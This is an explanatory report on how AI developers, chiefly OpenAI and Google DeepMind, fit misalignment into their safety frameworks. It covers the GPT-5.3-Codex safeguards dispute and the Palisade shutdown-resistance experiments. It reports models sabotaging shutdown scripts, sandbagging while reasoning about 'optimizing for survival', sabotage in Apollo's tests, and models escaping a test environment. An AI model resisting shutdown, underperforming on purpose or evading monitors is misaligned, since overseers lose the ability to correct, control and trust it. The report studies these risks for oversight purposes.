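# How AI developers decide when a misalignment risk moves from research into formal evaluation

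## What safety frameworks test for, and where misalignment fits

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for and how it will respond to the results. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have published such policies since September 2023. Most of the testing concerns misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Misalignment is a separate risk, where a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend, such as resisting shutdown or hiding what it can do. Through 2025, most developers either left misalignment out of their frameworks or listed it for further study.

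METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. Publication was voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

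### From threat model to release decision

The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which spells out each one. One risk it covers is that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to a specified harm. In the biological threat model, a person with basic technical training uses an AI model's help to make a weapon they could not have made alone, and biological attacks by non-state groups become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

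OpenAI uses the threat model to set a threshold, a level fixed in advance that triggers a required response. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention.

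OpenAI then evaluates the model. Its biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it chooses beforehand a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, it can order a "deep dive," such as probing by human experts or a study in a working laboratory. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, then decides whether the model has reached the threshold, based on all the evidence and not test scores alone.

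If a model crosses the High threshold for biology, OpenAI must protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Before releasing the model externally, OpenAI must also have safeguards it judges sufficient to minimise the risk, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, or restricting access. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group recommends for or against release, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

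Google's process follows the same basic steps. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies a risk, assesses how dangerous a model would be without protections, adds protections, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared companies' biological thresholds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found that they differ only slightly. They depend on whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat.

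### Why a capability test is enough for misuse

That question is about capability, meaning what a model is able to do. It leaves out the model's own goals because the threat model assumes a human attacker who already intends harm. The developer only has to find out whether the model can provide the skills the attacker lacks.

OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. The released model may decline to discuss pathogens, but a determined attacker might find a way around the refusal, so OpenAI counts refusal as a safeguard and excludes it when measuring capability. The testers deliberately remove the influence of the model's own tendencies. They also treat the result as a lower bound, since better techniques may later elicit more capability from the same model.

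Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability as an indirect proxy for risk, while noting that developers use capability thresholds more than any other type. A high score in biology does not show how many people will attempt an attack, but a developer can assume that somebody will when deciding what protections to build.

Some misuse risks are harder to test. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked risks in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Having a human attacker in the threat model removes one large unknown but does not guarantee a usable test.

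### Capability and propensity

With misalignment, no attacker directs the model, so harm requires both that the model can do the damaging thing and that it tends to do it. Researchers call this tendency a propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes it from capability, which is what a system can do. For example, a model may be able to disable its own monitoring but never try, or it may try often but lack the ability to succeed.

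*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) splits the problem further, into three conditions that must occur together for loss of control to arise: a misaligned motive, a capability that enables harm, and evasion of monitoring. Loss of control is the term in law and policy for humans losing the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. The paper's tests of current systems show why these conditions need to be measured separately. In simulations, most frontier models readily recognised that someone was monitoring them, but only some went on to interfere with the monitor. The paper calls for more realistic simulations.

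A capability test can rule out danger from misalignment if a model is too weak to deceive its overseers or act for long without help, because its tendencies then hardly matter. Google's misalignment threshold works this way, by measuring ability. Once a model crosses that threshold, developers can't tell from the score whether it behaves well.

Google DeepMind has different rules for accepting misuse and misalignment risks. For misuse, it considers how well its protections work, how widely it will deploy the model, what rival models already offer, and how often people have attempted such misuse. For misalignment, it also considers evidence about the model's propensities, and it may accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that serious harm would require. Google requires misuse protections only for external release, but its misalignment rules also cover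 high-risk internal deployments because a misaligned model could do damage while working inside the company.

Measuring a propensity is harder than measuring a capability, partly for mathematical reasons. Capability testers can use item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. In its simplest form, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability increases. Because the model separates the person's ability from the item's difficulty, results on one set of items can predict results on another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that propensities have lacked any such model, and that most existing measures only count how often a tendency appears. The paper proposes extending item response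 theory to propensities. This work is at an early stage, and its first scoring guides covered a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of speaking beyond one's knowledge, none of which is close to sabotage. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* has since added more traits.

Tests can also miss misbehavior because it is rare. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, tampers with its monitoring once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but a service running a million tasks a day would have about ten cases daily. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so all such tests are proxies.

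A model that recognises an evaluation may also behave differently in it, a problem that researchers call evaluation awareness. It may also sandbag, which means deliberately performing worse in a test than it would in real use. If a model sandbags in a biology evaluation, the developer underestimates the risk of misuse, so misuse and misalignment can't be assessed entirely separately. In 2025, OpenAI proposed either finding test methods that overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability.

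### Safety cases

No single score covers ability, tendency and protection together, so some developers use safety cases, a format from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer starts with an overall claim, such as "this coding agent will not cause severe harm inside the company", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

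In 2025, OpenAI listed claims of this sort for a misaligned model. A developer might argue from capability that the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself, or from propensity that it reliably follows instructions and shows few signs of deception. The developer might also argue that oversight would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would need. These last two arguments can hold even for a capable model with bad tendencies, although the oversight argument weakens if the model is good at evading oversight.

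Google adds a safety case to its risk assessment when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, a threshold at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI is more tentative and calls safety cases an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

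### Four states a risk can be in

People often say that a developer "tests for" a risk, and the phrase can describe four quite different situations:

- The developer studies the risk. In 2025 OpenAI put autonomous replication, which it defined to include resisting shutdown, on a list of areas needing better threat models and tests.
- The developer measures the risk and reports the result. OpenAI tests whether its GPT-6.2 agents bypass explicit denials of permission, and OpenAI describes those tests without naming a pass mark.
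- The developer measures the risk against a threshold. Google checks whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its own situation to reach a set level, and a model that reaches it gets periodic assessments of misalignment risk.
- The developer makes release depend on the result. In its 2025 framework OpenAI commits not to release a model that has reached the High threshold for biology until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

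A risk does not have to pass through these states in order, and one policy can combine several. Google's threshold, for instance, leads to a judgement about remaining risk, on which release depends. A threshold can also be less firm than its wording suggests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, contains three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI systems improving themselves.

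The label "research" causes the most confusion, because OpenAI can regularly test for a risk that it still classes as research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's Tracked Categories, the risks with thresholds attached, as areas with mature evaluations. Its Research Categories are areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the company's five criteria for tracking. The alignment tests that OpenAI now describes cover agents that attack systems outside their task, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The company follows the results across model generations and says that they inform its decisions, along with evidence from training and internal use. Its published description of the tests does not specify a result that would oblige it to act.

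The rules still partly cover misalignment, despite its research status. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, because such a model might get past the company's monitoring. However, this requirement is triggered by the model's cyber score, not by any measurement of its alignment.

### Which risks have thresholds

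METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it surveyed. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common threat models. All nine policies with thresholds covered biological weapons in some form, and six of the twelve covered automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind, the Korean company Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control by name.

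Several of these policies have changed since the survey. Google DeepMind issued a new version in April 2026, its fourth in two years, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a later edition of Anthropic's policy than the survey covered. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* still bases its weapons thresholds on how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. OpenAI is rewriting its framework too, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models.

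Even among the exceptions in METR's survey, misalignment fitted the scheme awkwardly. Naver named loss of control but set no capability threshold. Google called its approach exploratory and its levels illustrative. xAI set a numerical threshold on a test of whether models lie under pressure, but that is only one propensity among many. The startup Magic had a threshold for a model that could, when "prompted to do so", copy itself and pay for its own upkeep through cybercrime. By including the prompt, Magic put a human instruction back into the threat model, so a capability test could show whether a model met the threshold.

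## OpenAI's 2025 decision to class misalignment capabilities as research

OpenAI, like the AI company Magic, once had a threshold for a model that could copy itself and earn enough to cover its own costs. OpenAI set that threshold in 2023 and dropped it in April 2025, when it put self-replication and resistance to shutdown on a list of research topics.

### Model autonomy in the 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "model autonomy", meaning how much a model can do without a person directing it. OpenAI graded each as low, medium, high or critical.

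On the autonomy scale, a low-risk model could only take single actions when told to. A medium-risk model could chain actions together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server or completing a job on a freelance website. A high-risk model could do open-ended machine-learning work on a real company codebase, well enough to bring self-improvement significantly closer. A model was critical-risk if it could survive and copy itself at a profit on the open internet with minimal human instruction, get its own weights past existing security, or carry out AI research entirely by itself.

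OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was graded medium or lower, and to keep developing it only if that risk was graded high or lower. If a model had been able to survive and copy itself, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before doing any further work on the model other than safety work.

OpenAI mentioned shutdown resistance in its explanation of the critical level but not in the definition. It reasoned that a model able to copy itself would be very hard to control and might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. In its only sentence about misalignment itself, OpenAI wrote that guarding against critical risk would require "dependable evidence" that a model does not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly tells it to. It did not describe what such evidence would look like.

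OpenAI also had few ways to measure autonomy. It called its thresholds speculative. Its sample scorecard listed proposed tests, such as buying server space, finding freelance work and breaching the defences around the model's weights, but OpenAI made up the results for illustration.

### How version 2 split the category

Version 2 of the framework divides model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement stayed a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, became a Research Category, and so did autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI added three more Research Categories: sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. In 2023 OpenAI had tested for deception under persuasion. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now lists deception under undermining safeguards.

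OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category because it had separate tests for it and saw it as a distinct danger, since it could accelerate AI abilities so rapidly that people would struggle to keep up. OpenAI wrote that the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for tracking, though both could qualify later. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal described the signs that models might conceal things as "very much early glimmers" that the company wanted to understand. Agarwal added that the framework is for catastrophic risks and does not cover all of OpenAI's safety work.

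The split changed what OpenAI must do if it finds that a model can copy itself. The 2023 rules classed such a model as critical and required OpenAI to stop development until safeguards lowered the risk. Version 2 requires a halt only for Critical models in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and its listed response to self-replication is to start tracking it. One part of the old threshold, the danger of a model stealing its own weights, still falls under cyber risk, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

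OpenAI also raised the threshold for "critical", the top level for self-improvement. In 2023, a model would have reached it by finding and confirming a doubling of computing efficiency by itself. The 2025 threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or several months in which models advance five times as fast as they did in 2024.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these conditions:

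- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would reach the framework's bar of mass casualties or comparable economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools available in 2021.
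- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's then-recent *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed the list. Mowshowitz traces the "instantaneous or irremediable" condition in particular to Meta.

Measurability is the only condition that describes the available tests rather than the danger. OpenAI could leave a risk untracked because nobody knows how to test for it, even if the risk were plausible, enormous, new and permanent. The condition also specifies *capability* tests. On a literal reading, a good measure of how often a model misbehaves would not satisfy it, because that is a measure of propensity.

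OpenAI gives two reasons why a capability might be in research instead. It may need more study and threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously. Or it may do no direct harm but weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on for its tracked risks. For each Research Category OpenAI lists what it might do:

| Research Category | What it covers | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Acting over a long period without human direction, well enough to carry out something like a serious cyberattack | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category; settle further rules as the category matures |
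| Sandbagging | Performing significantly differently in tests than in real conditions | Use test methods that overcome it, or assume a cautiously high estimate of ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together amount to severe harm | Convert it to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it, or sabotaging protections | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, show that the safeguards withstand the behaviour |
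| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create a radiological threat, or get closer to a nuclear one, without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Autonomous replication is the only category that OpenAI marks for conversion to a Tracked Category. For sandbagging and undermining safeguards, its responses are to correct how it handles other risks. OpenAI does not say why it excludes these two from the Tracked Categories, but "no direct harm" fits both. If a model hides its knowledge of biology during a test, the hiding itself injures nobody, and OpenAI can respond by distrusting the score. Better tests for sandbagging would therefore not necessarily make it a Tracked Category, because poor measurement is not the main reason for its exclusion.

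### How a category could leave the research list

OpenAI commits to developing threat models for each Research Category, improving ways to measure it, and publishing summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also promises to review the latest research on each "periodically". The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal panel, receives the results and considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend changing OpenAI's practices or the framework.

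OpenAI does not specify how much evidence is enough or when the panel must decide. It promises to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not change any category. Even for autonomous replication, OpenAI does not say what would trigger the conversion, such as one successful test, a convincing threat model or an actual incident. It lists the conversion as a "potential" response.

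The panel's power is also limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can act without the panel, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions. The 2023 procedure was more formal, at least as written. It required a dedicated team to report monthly to the panel, the leadership and the board, and to argue for new risk categories as they emerged. A proposed change had to include draft wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it.

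OpenAI followed the division between the two lists in its early use of version 2. The first models it released under the new rules were o3 and o4-mini, and it reported that the panel had found neither to be High in any of the three Tracked Categories.

Research Categories still get tested. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a new coding model, includes an update on sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version. It told the model to sabotage another model through further training, for example by inserting a hidden weakness. The model's best result out of ten attempts averaged 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and well above human experts. The model rarely deceived anyone covertly. But it sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nothing in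 its instructions gave it a reason to, and in some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its release.

The sabotage tests were short, sandboxed and included explicit instructions, so they could not establish whether the model would sabotage real work or avoid being caught. But Apollo concluded that the scores may weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability to do harm. The framework did not require OpenAI to respond to a particular score. OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology, so underperformance there could not have lowered its classification. In self-improvement, OpenAI used two tests to rule out the High level and reported no correction for possible sandbagging.

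### Shutdown resistance against the five criteria

OpenAI did not publish an assessment of shutdown resistance against its criteria. An agent resists shutdown if, for example, it rewrites a script so that its operators can no longer turn it off. OpenAI's stated explanation covers replication as a whole and is essentially that the threat models are immature. How shutdown resistance would fare on each criterion therefore has to be inferred, though the definitions answer much of that question.

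One plausible path to severe harm is that a model with a harmful aim keeps running after people try to stop it and uses the extra time to do damage. But the damage comes from what the model does next, perhaps a cyberattack, and a threat model would have to specify that step. OpenAI's complaint about immaturity is most convincing on this point.

Resisting shutdown also need not cause severe harm. An agent that stays on for another hour to finish a spreadsheet, for example, harms nobody. OpenAI addresses this by defining its replication category as a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources *and* commit crimes that add up to severe harm, so resisting shutdown alone would not qualify. The definition also excludes a model that needs abilities from a Tracked Category to do all this, so one that spreads by hacking would presumably count as a cyber risk.

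The behaviour is probably net new, because a system would be inventing its own ways to stay on while its operators invented ways to stop it. Computer worms copied themselves and resisted removal long before 2021, but they followed a program somebody had written.

Whether the harm is irremediable depends on where the model runs. If it is on OpenAI's own servers, staff can revoke its access or cut the power, but they may be unable to shut it down if it has copied itself onto machines elsewhere. This could be why OpenAI put shutdown resistance and replication in the same category.

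Measurability is the hardest condition to meet. Some researchers have counted how often a model interferes with a shutdown script, but OpenAI's criterion requires a capability test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. Editing a script takes little skill, so a capable coding agent would pass a test of that ability whether or not it was dangerous. The interference rate is more informative, but it measures propensity rather than capability, and there is no established way to convert a rate in a staged test into a probability of mass casualties.

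Shutdown resistance by itself therefore does not meet several of the conditions, while the full replication bundle seems to fail mainly on measurement. Self-improvement complicates the comparison because its route to harm is also indirect. The danger lies in what later models might do, and OpenAI calls the consequences hard to predict. OpenAI may have treated self-improvement differently because it had usable tests, which seem to have mattered more than a finished threat model. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it tested whether the model could reproduce code changes from a large internal repository and diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

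### Misalignment as a safeguard requirement

OpenAI still requires safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber capability. If a model rated High or Critical in any Tracked Category also showed long-range autonomy, OpenAI's potential response would be to require those safeguards for that model too. OpenAI wrote that its approach to Critical models would have to withstand misalignment as well as malicious people, but it had not yet worked out the safeguards.

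To meet the High standard, OpenAI must address every plausible known way a misaligned model could cause severe harm with at least one claim of the kind found in a safety case. An appendix to the framework gives examples of evidence for these claims. For the claim that a model has sound values, testers could build situations designed to draw out deception, and staff could check whether earlier deployments had produced unexpected failures. For the claim that oversight works, testers could train a deliberately hostile agent and measure how many of its harmful actions the monitors catch. For the claim that a model cannot escape its restricted environment, OpenAI proposes "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break weaker versions of the real security controls, since a model that fails at this probably can't break the real ones.

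OpenAI offers these only as illustrations and acknowledges that many of the techniques need more research. The requirement is also narrow, since High capability in biology or self-improvement does not by itself require misalignment safeguards. Mowshowitz found this inconsistent, because OpenAI opens the same appendix by noting that several of its tracked capabilities become dangerous if a model acts on its own.

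### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The cyber trigger became relevant in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one of them, it succeeded in 80 percent of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold but decided that it could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

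OpenAI did not apply the full safeguards against misalignment to GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which a new California law had by then made binding. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. It based its claim about the model's autonomy on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

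Both readings have some support in the text. The framework's table of thresholds describes the risk in one column and lists the required safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy is in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no further condition. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous. But when version 2 came out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, had remarked in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text was unclear and that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

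Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement depends on an ability that OpenAI could not properly measure. The company admitted that it had neither robust evaluations nor a threshold for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. Some other evidence in its system card pointed towards autonomy. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex's performance in the simulated network suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in tests of autonomous work. This evidence does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have carried out a serious attack without direction, but it weakens any confident claim that the model could not.

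OpenAI treated the model as having the cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that capability out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. The framework does not require OpenAI to be equally cautious about both, because only the cyber capability has a threshold.

The safeguards would have taken substantial work. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring reviewed actions only after the model had taken them, so by OpenAI's own account it could not prevent harm in the way that a formal report on misalignment safeguards would require.

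California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

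### Thresholds and poor measurements

Critics had anticipated much of this in April 2025. Stein-Perlman wrote that the Research Categories in version 2 seemed good, and that its attention to misalignment inside the company was much better than the single sentence in the 2023 version. But Stein-Perlman objected that only cyber capability clearly triggered protection against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not specified how sure it had to be that the protection worked. Stein-Perlman also questioned whether, or when, OpenAI would measure the Research Categories, and noted that its promise to publish test results covered only the Tracked Categories.

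Mowshowitz objected to the criteria, arguing that a framework limited to named and measurable dangers leaves out the ones nobody has described yet, and called a strategy of defending only against moves that one can lay out in detail "doomed". The 2023 framework had at least set up a process for finding "unknown unknowns". Mowshowitz wanted autonomy and replication back among the tracked risks, because autonomy was advancing quickly and a new benchmark called RepliBench suggested that models were close to being able to copy themselves. Mowshowitz partly defended the condition that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, agreeing that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out, but worried that some harms only look reversible. For example, people whom an AI system has persuaded of something may no longer want to undo the harm.

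These objections suggest that unmeasured risks can escape binding rules. A company that only has to act on risks it can measure has less incentive to develop the measurements. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI held back tests for this reason, and its publication of Apollo's sabotage results is some evidence against it. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that unmeasured risks can escape the rules whatever the company's motives. The lack of a settled test for long-range autonomy made it easier for OpenAI to conclude that the safeguards did not apply.

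The value of a threshold depends on how reliable its test is. If a test produces many false alarms, a company will delay harmless models, and its staff will learn to explain the alarms away. A false pass is worse, because a model could recognise an alignment test and behave well in it, and the company might then relax its other precautions. Stein-Perlman made a related point when criticising the misalignment safeguards, arguing that testing how a model behaves cannot provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming, because a scheming model could act catastrophically too rarely for a test to catch it. If so, a threshold based on such tests would have offered little protection. The autonomy levels of 2023 also had speculative boundaries and made-up results, so OpenAI gave up less in 2025 than a comparison of the two documents suggests.

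Poor measurement is a better reason to avoid a precise pass mark than to have no default at all. Stein-Perlman suggested that companies add a safety buffer to capability tests to allow for whatever the tests might have missed. OpenAI had already proposed something similar for sandbagging, and it followed the same logic when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without proof. It could have done the same for long-range autonomy by assuming that a model has the ability until good tests show otherwise. OpenAI would then have needed stronger internal safeguards for a model that may not have needed them.

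## The shutdown resistance experiments and what they could not show

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI put resistance to shutdown on its research list, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research published results that seemed to provide the missing measurement. OpenAI's o3 model had interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and news outlets soon wrote about a "survival drive".

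Before a developer can attach a threshold to a test, the test has to measure the trait it is named after, and its result has to hold up when the prompt is reworded. The setting also has to resemble real use, and there has to be a plausible path from the behaviour to severe harm. Palisade's result, though striking, was weak on all four points.

### The test and its wordings

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave each model some easy maths problems to work through on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer was about to shut down. It could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on. Palisade counted only successful interference as resistance.

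The figure of 79 comes from runs in which Palisade had not told o3 to accept a shutdown. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied. xAI's Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that Palisade had given the models contradictory orders, since a model that accepts the shutdown cannot finish the problems. Palisade responded by testing four clearer wordings, all of which told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. The strongest added that this took priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell, but codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still resisted in 47 percent of tests.

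The models also resisted more often when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever built the application. Palisade could not explain the increase, which was surprising because OpenAI trains its models to put the builder's instructions first.

Palisade's full paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, followed in September 2025 and covered thirteen models. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) summarizes its main figures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models in the user's message to accept shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. With a clearer version of the instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs, and the wording that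 gave shutdown absolute priority cut this to 2 percent.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under the strictest wording. Where the instruction was placed may explain the conflict, since Thorstad's figures are for an instruction in the user's message and Palisade had already seen more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt. If so, the same model could score 2 percent or 97 percent on the same task, and a developer setting a threshold would have to decide which figure to treat as the model's rate.

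### Why the models resisted

The main reply to Palisade was *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind interpretability researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda. They built a similar environment, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times per condition, and read the model's written reasoning to see why it acted as it did.

Gemini complied with shutdown in 7 percent of runs when it had no advance instruction about it, and in 84 percent when the user's message included a warning that a shutdown might come and an instruction to comply. The researchers then rewrote the message to put shutdown above every other instruction and to explain how to comply. Gemini complied every time with this version, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with both versions of the rewritten message over 500 runs.

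Google DeepMind used a stricter measure than Palisade and counted anything except immediately going ahead with the shutdown as non-compliance. A model that looked around first and then complied was counted as failing, so the 7 percent figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent. Some of the failures were attempts to obey, in which Gemini issued no command because it treated stopping work as the way to accept the shutdown. The new message therefore explained what to do as well as making the priority clearer, so the jump from 84 to 100 percent can't be credited entirely to the clearer priority.

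A perfect score also cannot rule out a low rate of resistance. If a model resists with probability p, the chance of n runs in a row without resistance is (1 − p)^n. With 95 percent confidence, 1,000 such runs rule out any rate above about 0.3 percent, and 500 rule out any rate above about 0.6 percent. These bounds apply only to the wording and environment tested, and the researchers said that resistance could well reappear in a modified version.

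The best evidence about motive came from a control experiment that used the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that wanted to survive would still have had a reason to resist, but one that wanted to finish its task would not. Gemini's reasoning also fits this explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after being warned, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89 percent of those cases, it had also said the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

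The researchers concluded that the environment showed a risk of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They used "misalignment" only for a model that pursues its own agenda. Overriding a shutdown to finish a maths quiz would still count as misalignment under a broader definition that includes any unintended action.

Palisade agreed with more of this than the press coverage suggested. Its researchers said they had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that they too thought the models were trying to complete the task. But they didn't think ambiguity was enough to explain the results. The strictest wording had not eliminated shutdown resistance in every model, and ambiguity did not explain why resistance increased when the instruction was moved to the system prompt. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wordings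 in its own environment, they worked less well than the ones Google DeepMind had written.

Palisade favors the explanation that reinforcement learning taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions, according to Live Science's report on the company's October update. In this training, a model attempts a problem and an automatic grader rewards it for a correct result. One reader of Palisade's July post had tested a version of the idea by rewriting the prompt to describe a grader that would award points for the shutdown once the warning had come. With the best version of the prompt, o3 and o4-mini each resisted shutdown in none of 100 runs, and codex-mini resisted in one. The reader had tuned the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3's result is the fairest test.

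The evidence on whether models resist shutdown in order to survive is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance rose substantially in every model they tested when a message warned that the model would "never run again". But when nearly the same warning was added to the reader's prompt, models resisted in at most 2 runs in 100, and Google DeepMind's threat to wipe the model had no effect. The threat seems to matter mainly when the model has not been told clearly which instruction takes priority. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

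### Whether the test measures what it is named after

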